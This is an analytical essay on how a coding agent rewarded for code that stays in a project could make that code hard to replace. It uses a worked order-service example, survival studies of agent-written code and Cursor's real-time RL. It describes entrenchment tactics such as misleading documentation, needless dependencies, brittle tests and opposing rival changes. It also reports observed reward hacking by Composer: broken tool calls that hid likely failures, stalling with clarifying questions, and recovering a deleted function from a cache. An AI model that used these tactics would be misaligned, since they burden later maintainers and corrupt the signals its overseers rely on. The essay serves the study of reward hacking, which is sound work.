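# How a coding agent could make its code hard to replace

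## What makes code hard to replace

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. Examples are GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a repository, which others review before someone merges it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that the research dataset AIDev holds 932,791 pull requests that these five agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025. In code review, a maintainer mainly sees the diff, the list of lines added and removed, and asks questions before approving or refusing the change. Tests are small programs that run the code and check its results. Many projects run them on every pull request and hold back changes that fail. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does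 for its users.

If a training process rewards an agent when its merged code stays in the project, the agent can earn the reward by writing code that nobody wants to replace or code that is hard to replace. It could make its code harder to replace by writing documentation that discourages maintainers from changing it, creating abstractions that others cannot follow, spreading dependencies across the project, adding tests that fail on correct rewrites, and opposing rival changes in review comments.

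A hypothetical order service will serve as a running example. It has six modules: `api` receives requests from a web shop, `orders` records what customers buy, `billing` charges them, `reports` adds up the sales, `notify` sends the emails, and `pricing` calculates what everything costs. An agent wrote `pricing` and stored money as decimal fractions such as 19.99. Computers usually hold such numbers only approximately (in most languages, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004), so the totals contain small errors. A developer now opens a pull request that would rewrite `pricing` to store money as whole cents, 1999 instead of 19.99. This pull request is a competing change, meaning one that would rewrite, bypass or remove code the agent wrote earlier.

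### The five parts of replacement cost

Replacing code means putting different code in its place while keeping the behaviour users need. Writing the new code, such as a pricing module, may be the smallest part of the work. The other five parts are the ones an earlier author can influence.

Code gets replaced only if somebody decides to try, and people often don't. In *How to Optimize for Change*, swyx observes that the quickest response to a system that is hard to replace is usually to add a workaround, and that code ossifies once developers are afraid to change it. Documentation can influence that decision. If a context file (a file such as AGENTS.md that coding agents read as instructions) warns that the decimal fractions in pricing are deliberate and that other modules rely on them, the whole-cents change may be abandoned before anyone writes a line of it, whether or not the warning is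 true. There would then be no rejected pull request for anyone to find.

A developer who decides to replace the old code has to understand it, including behaviour that nobody intended. *Write code that is easy to delete, not easy to extend*, from the blog programming is terrible, points out that callers come to rely on a function's observed behaviour rather than its documented behaviour. If pricing code rounds half a cent up in one place and down in another, some invoice may depend on the difference. Understanding the code takes longer when it contains an opaque abstraction, which is a layer of code whose behaviour can't be understood from its interface and which takes more effort to learn than it saves.

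Code is also harder to replace when more code depends on it. If the new version of pricing returns 1999 where the old one returned 19.99, any caller that still expects the old format charges a hundred times too much. Each added dependency on pricing is one more place to find and change. On *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents remove obsolete code from repositories, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded less often as the reference solution deleted more lines and as it touched more files, because an agent must check each deletion against callers and shared interfaces elsewhere. Removing code is easier than replacing it, and big tasks are harder for many reasons, so this trend supports the claim that dependencies make code harder to replace but is little help in estimating how much harder.

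The replacement code also has to pass the existing tests, some of which may be brittle. A brittle test can fail after a change that introduces no bug. For instance, a test might check that the pricing code calls a particular internal rounding function. A rewrite that doesn't call it would fail the test even if every customer were charged the right amount. The developer must then work out whether the failure comes from a bug and, if it doesn't, edit the test and justify the edit.

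The last part of replacing code is getting the change approved. Reviewers can ask for benchmarks, a migration plan, or smaller changes. Each request adds work, though many are sensible.

### Entrenchment and survival on merit

Code that does a difficult job takes some effort to replace, however it is written. Let *f* be the effort that the code's function requires, *x* any effort beyond that, and *b* the most effort that the benefits of a replacement would justify. Sensible maintainers leave the code alone as long as *b* is less than *f* + *x*.

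Code survives on merit when *b* is small because the code is good enough that a replacement would bring little. Code is entrenched when it survives because replacing it takes much more work than its function requires, so that *f* < *b* < *f* + *x*. Suppose switching to whole cents would save the order service ten days of chasing rounding errors, and replacing the pricing module should take four days, given what it has to do. The rewrite is worth doing. If the way the agent built the module adds another eight days, the rewrite would take twelve days and no longer be worth doing, even though the module is no better.

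Measuring how long code lasts will not separate the two. Rahman and colleagues measured code survival, the time that merged lines stay in a repository before someone changes or deletes them, for 648,959 lines in 215 open-source repositories. By the end of 2025, developers and agents had modified 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones, with every pull request weighted equally. Without that weighting, the difference in how soon lines changed was no longer statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues also warn that code may survive because it works, because its defects have not surfaced, or because people rarely touch that part of the system. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), found that the result for Devin depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's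 code being modified sooner than human code when they treated each line as independent, but only 3 did after allowing for lines in the same repository changing together. Neither study estimates *f* or *x*.

Cryptographic libraries are a hard case for the definition. Replacing one justifiably takes a lot of work, since a new version must interoperate with everyone else's software and a subtle mistake can expose secrets. That work belongs to *f*. But *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing and Specter, 2021) examined vulnerabilities in eight widely used libraries and found that only 27.2% were cryptographic issues, while 37.2% were memory-handling errors. It also found that the libraries were more complex than comparable software of other kinds, and that complexity correlated strongly with insecurity. Vulnerability counts don't measure how hard a library is to replace, but the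 result suggests that some of the difficulty has little to do with cryptography. A library can survive partly on merit and still have some *x*. Entrenchment is therefore better treated as a share of the difficulty than as a label for a whole file, and estimating that share requires a comparison with other code that does the same job.

Usefulness also complicates the estimate. *Inertia in the interface* (2019) observes that the more useful a piece of software is, the more systems depend on it and the scarier it becomes to change. A pricing module may therefore have many callers because it is useful.

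The opposite case is a messy script that survives because nobody uses it. Nobody has tried to replace it, so the difficulty of replacing it, however great, is not what has kept it alive. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a large example in the social network's published code. A 2025 update rebuilt the *For You* feed around a single main pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. By the audit's count, the old pipelines' files read 36 parameters that the July 2023 version defined but the current version does not. These pipelines survive because of disuse, not merit or entrenchment, but they would count as successes if success were measured by survival.

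Disused code can still cause problems, though. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) reviews earlier experiments which found that dead code makes a program harder to understand. In one case study, 48% of developers' modifications to dead methods were unnecessary. A dead script can also become entrenched later, when someone wants to delete it but nobody dares to say that this is safe.

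### Four origins of the same code

Suppose that pricing really is entrenched. It could have become so in four ways, and the files might look identical in each.

Code most often becomes hard to replace by accident. In *Three Laws of Software Complexity*, Mahesh Balakrishnan imagines a database that keeps its storage engine behind a clean interface so that engineers can swap one engine for another. Someone then adds a single call to the interface, getLevelSize, which makes sense only for engines that arrange their data in levels. After that, the database cannot easily run on any other kind of engine. Haste has the same effect on a larger scale. According to research by the management scholar Alan MacCormack, which Swizec summarises in *Empirical evidence for code modularity*, the core of a system takes shape early, when there is no time to think about architecture, and later versions are built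 on top of it.

Selection can make a codebase harder to replace without anyone making a bad decision, because the easy modules get replaced and the hard ones remain. Imagine a project with 100 modules, half easy to replace and half hard, that replaces 30% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones each year. After three years, about 17 of the original easy modules and 43 of the original hard ones are left, so the hard share of the remaining originals has risen from 50% to 71% without any module getting worse. Balakrishnan adds that easy code can also become hard. He defines a well-designed system as one that is easy to change, so people keep changing it until one change makes it hard to change, and it stays that way. swyx quotes the engineer Malte Ubl on the same point: "Easy-to-replace systems tend to get replaced with hard-to-replace systems."

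Data on human code fit this picture but don't prove it. Spinellis and colleagues (2021) traced 3.3 billion events in the lives of code elements across 89 repositories. The median line lived about 2.4 years, and young lines were more likely to change or disappear than old ones. In the imaginary project, the yearly replacement rate also falls, from 17.5% of the modules in the first year to about 14% of the remainder in the third, because the modules that are easy to replace are replaced first. But the rate would also fall if programmers fixed most mistakes soon after making them, and Spinellis and colleagues found no factor that significantly influenced longevity across projects.

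Only a trained system could make its code hard to replace out of a habit learned from reward. If training rewards an agent when its code stays in place, it reinforces whatever the agent did beforehand, including adding extra layers and callers, even if the agent has no notion of protecting its code. Market pressure has a similar effect on human designers. Balakrishnan argues that systems competing for users tend to provide every feature application developers want, which wins users and also makes it difficult for a rival to substitute a different implementation.

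Deliberate planning would mean that the agent foresees a competing change and chooses a design because it would obstruct that change. No published work documents a coding agent doing this to protect its own code.

The code alone rarely shows which of the four causes produced it. *being indispensable* (2009) describes a colleague who proudly displayed a 2,000-line database procedure he had just finished. When told that it looked impossible to understand, he replied, "hey, job security, right?" He may have been revealing a motive or only joking, and the procedure would have looked the same if he had merely been in a hurry. Evidence of the cause has to come from a log of the agent's reasoning, from running the same agent with and without the reward, or, for selection, from the modules that people have already replaced.

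### Job security as a human precedent

Programmers joked about all this long before coding agents existed. In *How To Write Unmaintainable Code*, a satire that first appeared in *Java Developers' Journal*, Green (1997) promises readers who follow his rules "a lifetime of employment", since nobody else will be able to maintain their code. In *Job Security*, a column in *IEEE Software*, Spinellis (2009) starts with a colleague whose employer was about to lay off hundreds of developers. He felt safe because he was one of two people in his group who really understood the code. Spinellis then gives mock advice on getting into that position.

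Green and Spinellis already describe three of the five tactics. On dependencies, Green recommends making every method and variable public and designing an airline reservation system so that adding one airline requires changes in at least 25 places. Spinellis recommends as much coupling as possible, with a few circular dependencies so that changes "cascade in a loop". On opaque abstractions, Spinellis lists useless layers, to be excused as something the project might need in future, and Green's longer version of February 2000 adds wrappers four levels deep that only call one another under different names. The documentation tactic appears in a weaker form, since both advise letting comments go stale and explaining as little as possible, which confuses maintainers but doesn't steer them. Green comes closest to steering them when he suggests keeping old code with comments so cryptic that maintainers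 will be "too scared to touch" it.

Neither Green nor Spinellis lists brittle tests. Spinellis recommends the reverse, having no test infrastructure, so that even a trivial change is risky. Neither describes arguing against a colleague's proposed change in review, though in the 2000 version Green does tell the programmer to insist that others follow his idiosyncratic formatting in "his" modules. Because both pieces are satire, they are poor evidence of how often anyone uses these patterns on purpose, though they are good evidence that working programmers recognise them.

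Spinellis also points out that a company stuck with unmaintainable code can still abandon the product and dismiss the team that wrote it. In the order service, a pricing module that nobody can replace on its own might block the whole-cents change for years, then be discarded all at once when the company buys a different order system.

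## Why a reward for surviving code could favour these tactics

Training could teach an agent to make its code hard to replace only if five conditions hold. Some of the training must reward code that stays in a project. Whether code stays must depend on how much work it would take to replace, as well as on how good it is. Making code harder to replace must sometimes be easier than making it better. The rest of the training must not penalise this behaviour enough to cancel the gain. Finally, the reward must arrive late enough for the extra work to have deterred someone from replacing the code, yet early enough for the training to use it. This timing condition is currently the weakest part of the argument.

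### Training on what users keep

The clearest public example comes from Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name. Cursor trains its own model, Composer, partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a program gives each result a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of these tasks are simulated. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes another source of reward, Cursor's users. Cursor gives them a version of Composer, records how they respond, converts the responses into rewards and uses those rewards to train the next version. The cycle takes about five hours.

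Cursor checked the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions. The measure "agent edit persists in codebase" rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report persistence as a test result and don't say that it is the reward. But they say part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes, and keeping or removing an edit is about the most direct response a user can give. Cursor therefore probably rewards persistence, though this is unconfirmed.

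Code survival can also shape an agent without being part of the reward. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and context. If Cursor keeps choosing versions with a higher Keep Rate, it is selecting for code that stays, much as a reward would. Heule and Katz treat a low Keep Rate as a sign that the agent's first answer was poor, because the user had to fix it or ask again. That is reasonable when an edit disappears within hours, but a high Keep Rate is harder to interpret over longer intervals, since old code may remain because people are reluctant to remove it.

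### What a reward for survival pays for

Suppose replacing the order service's pricing module would take *C* days of work, where *C* is *f* + *x* from the previous section, and bring a benefit worth *B* days. Somebody replaces the module when *B* is greater than *C*. Nobody knows *B* yet, because it depends on what the shop will need next year, so assume it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *M* days. The chance that the module survives is then *C*/*M*.

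With *M* = 10 and *C* = 2, the module survives 20% of the time. Better code leaves less to gain from a replacement, and if it halves *M* to 5, survival rises to 40%. If the agent instead keeps the quality the same but makes the module take four days longer to replace, *C* rises to 6 and survival rises to 60%.

The project's interests look different. It either keeps the old module and loses *B* days to its shortcomings, or spends *C* days replacing it, whichever takes less time.

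| Version of the module | Range of *B* | *C* | Chance of survival | Average cost to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 0 to 10 days | 2 days | 20% | 1.8 days |
| Better code | 0 to 5 days | 2 days | 40% | 1.6 days |
| Harder to replace | 0 to 10 days | 6 days | 60% | 4.2 days |

A reward for survival ranks the hard-to-replace module first, though it costs the project more than twice as much as either of the others.

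Since survival is *C*/*M*, doubling the work needed to replace the code raises survival as much as halving the range of benefits. For small changes, however, adding work has a larger effect. Starting from the first row, one extra day of work raises survival from 20% to 30%, while taking a day off the top of the range raises it only to 22%. In general, a small addition to *C* raises survival *M*/*C* times as much as an equal reduction in *M*, which is five times as much here. The incentive to make code harder to replace, rather than reduce the benefits of replacing it, is therefore greatest when the code is easy to replace and would gain a lot from being replaced.

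Good design can even go unrewarded. Clear code usually contains fewer mistakes and is also easier to replace. If a tidier pricing module halves *M* to 5 days and *C* to 1 day, the average time lost to the project falls from 1.8 days to 0.9, but the module's chance of survival stays at 20%, so the agent earns no extra reward for the improvement.

Real maintainers don't calculate *B* and *C*, and the numbers are invented, but there is evidence that code's survival depends on much besides its quality. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict at merge time which files changed by agents would change again. A model using the words in the code ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler model using only the file's size and recent history did so 78% of the time. This suggests that how long code lasts depends partly on the file it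 is in. It doesn't establish that code also lasts longer when it is harder to replace, for which the evidence is mostly common sense.

Whether it is easier to make code hard to replace than to make it better depends on the task. To improve pricing code, the agent has to get the rounding right on every kind of invoice, and it may not know what the shop will sell next year. Adding a wrapper or another caller takes only more code, and it makes a rewrite harder whatever the reason for it. But extra code can contain extra bugs, which give people a reason to remove it. On a small, well-specified function, an agent can simply write good code and has little to gain from making it hard to replace. The claim that making code hard to replace is easier than improving it rests on argument rather than measurement, and is most plausible for large modules with vague requirements.

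### When the reward arrives

Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues, but competing changes take far longer to appear. In the data that Rahman and colleagues collected, lines that were eventually modified lasted a median of about 40 days, and only about a tenth of human-written lines changed within two weeks. The developer who wants whole cents may arrive a year after the agent wrote the pricing module. Training will have used the module's reward long before then, so feedback from the first hour has almost no chance of reinforcing entrenchment.

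Feedback within an hour of an edit might favour the cruder tactic of spreading changes over many files. A user who dislikes an edit can undo it, but undoing one spread over twelve files is more trouble than undoing ten lines in one file. Feedback this quick would not favour tests or documentation written for people who have yet to join the project.

Jackson and colleagues expect the delay to grow. As agents take on longer tasks in the background, users may return only every few hours or less often, and will then judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Even this delay would be far shorter than the months that a competing change may take. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post from May 2026, doesn't mention real-time RL, but it describes a difficulty that any long delay would make worse. When one final score covers hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model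 reads and writes), it is hard to determine which decision helped or hurt. Cursor inserts a hint at the point where the model went wrong and trains the model towards what it would have done with the hint. This suits a mistake that someone can locate at once, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It would be much harder to find the design decision that discouraged a maintainer from replacing the code eight months later.

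A slow reward would also mean training on data from an outdated model. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the model they are training, or one nearly identical to it, because older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor released a new version every five hours and measured the reward after six months, the data would come from a model roughly 870 versions behind the current one.

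A developer could avoid the wait by training a second model to predict whether code will survive and using its prediction as the reward. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent history predicted survival better than the code itself did. This suggests that an agent could score well by putting its code in files with few recent changes, without making that code harder to replace.

Simulating maintenance would be a more dangerous shortcut. A developer could give the agent's finished repository to other agents, ask them to make fifty changes, and reward the first agent according to how many of its lines remain. This would compress years of maintenance into an afternoon, so a design that made the code hard to replace would be rewarded soon enough for training to reinforce it. Someone might build this with good intentions, to teach agents to write durable code.

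### Who bears the cost

Training already contains some penalties that would discourage entrenchment. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward in Composer's simulated tasks depends on whether the code is correct, succinct and in keeping with software engineering principles, and further rewards cover coding style. Four layers of wrappers should lose marks for succinctness. The training also charges the model for the amount of work it does, using the formula

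L(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *x* is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The charge for one more unit of work is the slope of this curve, (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which falls as the task grows. With the invented values *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, an extra unit costs 1 at the start of a task and only 0.1 once *x* has reached 99. Cursor has a good reason for this, since users notice a delay more on a quick request than on a long one. A side effect is that unnecessary code costs least on large tasks, where there is already a great deal for a reviewer to read.

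The team also watches for unexpected behaviour and sometimes adds a reward to correct it. During Composer 2's training, for example, the team noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments.

Monitoring has also caught reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues give two examples from real-time RL. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor responded by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until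 Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Later, in simulated tasks that required Composer 2.5 to rebuild a deleted feature, Cursor found it recovering a function's signature from a leftover cache. These examples show that a model can learn to exploit gaps in a reward without any human having thought of them first.

Cursor's reply to this worry is that real users expose cheating better than a benchmark does. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who are trying to get something done are less likely to tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition a better model.

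This is a fair point about broken tool calls and needless questions, because both hurt the user immediately. Entrenchment would hurt somebody else. In the order service, the developer who asked for a pricing module is satisfied because it works. The developer who wants whole cents arrives a year later and may never have used the agent. If she gives up, nobody files a bug report, and the old lines count as kept. If she asks Composer to do the rewrite and it struggles, her complaints lower the reward for that later session, not for the one that produced the design. The reply works better for a one-person project, where the user is also the later maintainer, or for a company that traces late failures back to the original session.

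People do most of the later work on agent code. In their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues found that human developers made 1,816 of the 2,070 commits (recorded changes) that modified it, or 87.7%. Meanwhile, the original users are checking the code less closely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports, from Cursor's own data, that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. The median pull request also more than doubled in size after the first week of January, according to Cursor. Both trends make the original user less likely to notice a design that causes trouble later.

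None of the penalties that Cursor describes measures how much effort the code would take to maintain later. Rewards for style and succinctness would discourage some of the clumsier ways of increasing that effort, but probably not a tidy module that twenty other parts of the code call unnecessarily.

### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

Economists have studied a similar incentive in company managers. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models a manager who chooses a company's investments and whom the shareholders can dismiss. Some investments are worth more under this manager than under anybody else. For example, the manager of a shipping company might know every port official in one country. If he moves the fleet there, a successor would earn less from the same ships. Shleifer and Vishny argue that such a manager has a reason to favour these investments even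 when others would earn the shareholders more, because they make him more expensive to replace. He can then use that security to obtain higher pay and more freedom.

The parallel is useful because nothing in it resembles sabotage. The ships are real and the routes make money. The shareholders may understand exactly what has happened and still be right to keep the manager, just as the maintainers of pricing may be right to leave it alone once replacing it would take an extra eight days of work.

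The comparison with the shipping manager fails in other ways. He is protected because the investment is worth so much only if he stays. Agent code doesn't need its author to stay, since people do most of the later work on it. When an agent does modify agent code, it is nearly always the one that wrote it. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, Devin made 85 of the 88 agent modifications to Devin's code. That probably reflects which tool a project uses more than any special knowledge of the code. The agent also has no salary to negotiate, and a survival reward protects its lines of code rather than the agent itself, which may be several versions out of date.

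The more important difference is foresight. A manager who expects to stay for ten years can work out the advantage of being hard to replace once and act on it. Reinforcement learning instils the behaviour only if the agent happens to try it and is rewarded for it many times, and so far the reward has come too early to reflect whether the code survives. An agent that can reason about its own reward might adopt the behaviour without that repetition, as the manager does, though nobody has yet documented this.

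### Drift without a reward

Hard-to-replace code would accumulate even if nobody rewarded survival, because people keep changing code that is easy to change until it becomes hard to change. Balakrishnan states this as the first of his *Three Laws of Software Complexity* and concludes that code in general becomes slower to change over time.

Hard modules can come to outnumber easy ones even if the programmers are competent and their changes do no more harm than good. Suppose developers change each easy module 20 times a year and each hard module twice a year, and every change has a 2% chance of turning an easy module hard or a hard module easy. Easy modules then turn hard at a rate of 0.4 a year, while hard modules turn easy at a rate of only 0.04. In the long run, ten out of eleven modules are hard, because developers rarely change a module once it becomes hard.

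Balakrishnan overstates his law by allowing no exceptions. Under an older law by the software researcher Lehman, as the blog Entropic Thoughts summarises it, changes to software make it more complex, and so harder to change again, unless somebody works to counter the effect. In the example, a team that also repaired hard modules at a rate of 0.2 a year would cut their long-run share from 91% to about 63%.

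This drift alone may explain a rise in the share of hard-to-replace code in a project that uses agents. But a survival reward could also train an agent to write more of it. Suppose an agent writes a hundred modules and ten happen to become hard to replace. Those ten are more likely to survive and earn the reward, which can reinforce whatever the agent did when writing them.

### Whether agent code lasts longer

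If survival rewards were already producing entrenchment, agent code should outlast human code. Rahman and colleagues compared the two using 2,794 merged pull requests. They report the result as a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which people modify agent lines that have not yet been modified, divided by the same rate for human lines. If people modify 100 of every 10,000 untouched human lines in a week, a ratio of 0.83 means they modify 83 of every 10,000 untouched agent lines.

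When Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same repository and gave every pull request equal weight, the ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93. When they gave every line equal weight instead, the ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. They use an invented repository to show why the weighting matters so much. One pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody ever changes. The share of code that people have modified is then 91% if every line has equal weight and 1% if every pull request does.

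Agent and human lines changed at about the same rate in the first two weeks (a ratio of 1.01), but the ratio then fell to 0.85 up to day 90 and to 0.65 after that. Entrenchment would produce roughly this pattern, since big rewrites tend to come late, but there are more mundane explanations. The advantage came mainly from Copilot and Codex, and the pull requests of the agents that developers supervise were merged about ten weeks later than the human ones, so their later months fell in a different part of the year. When Rahman and colleagues compared these agents' code with human code from the same repository and month, the ratio was 0.96, with a wide interval of 0.74 to 1.24. The same agents also put 35.6% of their lines in test files, against 24.1% for people, and lines in test files tend to last longer regardless of author. Adjusting for each file's history removed about a quarter of the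 overall difference.

In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the method. They ran 88 analyses, each with a different combination of choices, such as how to follow a line that moves and whether to count lines or whole blocks. Half concerned the supervised agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). Agent code lasted longer than human code in 24 of those 44 analyses and changed sooner in one, with no significant difference in the other 19. The remaining 44 analyses concerned Devin, which works with less supervision. There was no significant difference in 40 of them, while Devin's code lasted longer in one and changed sooner in three.

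Earlier studies disagreed on whether human code lasts longer than agents' code. Popescu and colleagues found that it does, Xia and Miller found little difference, and Kraishan found that the answer varied between agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied follow-up fixes instead, and Sawada and colleagues studied who maintains the files. Rahman and colleagues applied approximations of all five study designs to their own data.

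| Study | Original result | Result when re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Over three weeks, human commits keep all their lines more often than any agent's | Agrees for Claude Code and Devin; within repositories only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
| Xia and Miller | Similar survival (hazard ratio 1.11, not significant), but more bug fixes to agent code (1.49) | Similar survival (0.92, not significant); the ratio for bug fixes is 0.68 or 1.37 depending on how software labels the changes, neither significant |
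| Kraishan | Over 90 days, Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor code changes less than human code; Codex and Devin match it | Agrees for Copilot; no agent differs after allowing for the repository |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agent pull requests have 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days | 0.86 for any modification, not significant; the outcomes aren't comparable |
| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of the maintenance on agent files | 88.2% |

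On this evidence, code from the supervised agents, most of it Copilot's, may last somewhat longer than human code, while Devin's shows no reliable difference. We can learn little about survival rewards from either result, because the pull requests date from August 2025 or earlier, well before Cursor described real-time RL for Composer. Cursor's code in the dataset, from only 44 pull requests, had a ratio of 1.81, which suggests that it was changed sooner than human code, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

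Even if agent code consistently survived at a much higher rate than human code, this would not show that it was entrenched. In the example with *B* and *C*, a survival rate of 60% could come from a module that takes six days to replace, where replacement would save up to ten days. It could also come from a better module that takes two days to replace, where replacement would save at most three and a third. Survival data give only *C*/*M*, the ratio of replacement time to maximum benefit. Finding *C* itself would require timing developers on the same replacement task for agent modules and for human modules that do the same job.

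## Dependencies on the agent's own modules

Each caller of a module adds to the work of replacing it. An agent can therefore raise *x*, the replacement effort beyond what the module's function requires, by giving the rest of the project reasons to use the module. The module can still do its own job as before.

### Counting dependencies

One module depends directly on another if it uses that module's code, usually through an import line at the top of a file. Under the definition in *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014), if A depends on B, a change to B may force a change to A. Dependencies also form chains. In the order service, `api` uses `orders` and `orders` uses `pricing`, so `api` depends indirectly on `pricing`. Coupling is how much modules depend on one another, and a module's fan-in is the number of other modules that use it directly.

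Fan-in ignores the chains. To include them, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, mapped the dependencies in whole programs, and their work produced a measure called propagation cost. It is the share of all module pairs in which the first module depends directly or indirectly on the second. Roughly, it gives the fraction of the system that a change to a randomly chosen module could affect. For a system of *N* modules,

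propagation cost = (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*ₙ) / *N*², with *n* = *N*,

where each *V* is the number of modules that one module depends on, directly or indirectly. Every module counts itself, since a change to a module always affects that module.

At first, `api` uses `orders` and `reports`, while `orders` and `billing` use `pricing`. The agent then adds two general helpers to `pricing`, one that formats dates and one that retries failed network requests. `reports` starts using the date helper, and `notify` starts using the retry helper. The agent also makes `pricing` import `orders` to look up a customer's past purchases and work out a discount.

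| Module | Depends on, at first | Count | Depends on, afterwards | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `api` | itself, `orders`, `reports`, `pricing` | 4 | itself, `orders`, `reports`, `pricing` | 4 |
| `orders` | itself, `pricing` | 2 | itself, `pricing` | 2 |
| `billing` | itself, `pricing` | 2 | itself, `pricing`, `orders` | 3 |
| `reports` | itself | 1 | itself, `pricing`, `orders` | 3 |
| `notify` | itself | 1 | itself, `pricing`, `orders` | 3 |
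| `pricing` | itself | 1 | itself, `orders` | 2 |
| Total | | 11 of 36 (31%) | | 17 of 36 (47%) |

The fan-in of `pricing` has risen from 2 to 4. The helpers account for two of the six extra pairs. The import of `orders` adds the other four, because everything that uses `pricing` now also depends on `orders`. Without that import, the total would have been 13, or 36%.

The developer who wants to store money in whole cents used to have only `pricing` and its two callers to check. Now there are four callers, and five of the six modules are involved. How much work this adds depends on the change. *Complexity and Coupling* (2025) reports the programmer Kent Beck's definition that two modules are coupled when a change to one cascades to the other. If she only changes how `pricing` stores money, she can leave the retry helper where it is, and `notify` needs no edit. If the company replaces `pricing`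 with a purchased service, somebody has to move the helpers elsewhere and edit `reports` and `notify`, neither of which depends on how prices work.

Either way, the import of `orders` makes the two modules depend on each other. `pricing` now reads old amounts from `orders`, and `orders` gets new ones from `pricing`, so both have to switch to cents at the same time.

### The forms that dependence takes

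Dependencies on general helpers in a specific module are the easiest to see and undo. They appear in import lines, and in many languages a code editor can move a function and update its callers automatically. They raise fan-in quickly but add little to *x* unless there are very many of them.

A module is harder to replace once its types appear in other modules' interfaces. Suppose `pricing` defines a `Price` type that holds an amount, a currency and a discount, and functions in `orders` return it. Code in `api` that calls those functions then handles `Price` objects without importing `pricing`. A list of direct imports omits this dependency, but propagation cost counts it because `api` reaches `pricing` through `orders`. Anyone replacing `pricing` must either provide a compatible `Price` type or change every function that uses it. The type is useful because it can stop a programmer from adding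 euros to dollars, but the project could get the same protection by defining `Price` in a small separate module.

Circular imports, like the one between `pricing` and `orders`, make modules depend on themselves through other modules, which Sosa, Mihm and Browning (2013) call cyclicality. An import graph shows these cycles, but ordinary measures of coupling can miss how many files they involve. Baldwin and colleagues compared an early version of the Mozilla browser suite with a large commercial system. The two had similar scores on a standard coupling metric, 5.39 and 4.86, but the largest cyclic group, in which every file depends on every other, held 33% of Mozilla's files and only 3.5% of the commercial system's.

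Baldwin and colleagues then examined 1,286 releases of 17 applications. Most releases had one dominant cyclic group, but its size varied widely, even between systems that performed the same function. The group tended to be smaller in software from open, distributed organisations than in software from closed ones whose developers worked in one place. Systems with the same general function can differ in their features, but variation on this scale suggests that some of the coupling belongs to *x* rather than to the job.

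Dependencies through shared data formats don't appear in an import graph. In the original order service, `reports` imports nothing, but it must get the sales figures from somewhere. If it reads a file in which `orders` stores the totals, it would misread every total after the whole-cents rewrite. The first count, 11 of 36, did not include this dependency.

A project's history can sometimes reveal a hidden dependency. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), a study of a large library of computer-checked mathematics, describes counting how many merged pull requests changed both modules in each pair. If two modules often change together but neither imports the other, they probably share a hidden dependency. The method needs several past changes, so it would miss a shared format that an agent introduced last month. It could also raise false alarms if an agent habitually edits unrelated files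 in one pull request.

Callers can even depend on behaviour that nobody promised. Hyrum's law holds that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation promises. Feathers adds in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users can force unwanted backward compatibility on a project this way. For example, `pricing` may happen to list the most expensive item first, and `notify` may put the first item in the subject line of its emails. A rewrite of `pricing` that lists the items in another order would then produce the wrong subject lines, even if every price is correct.

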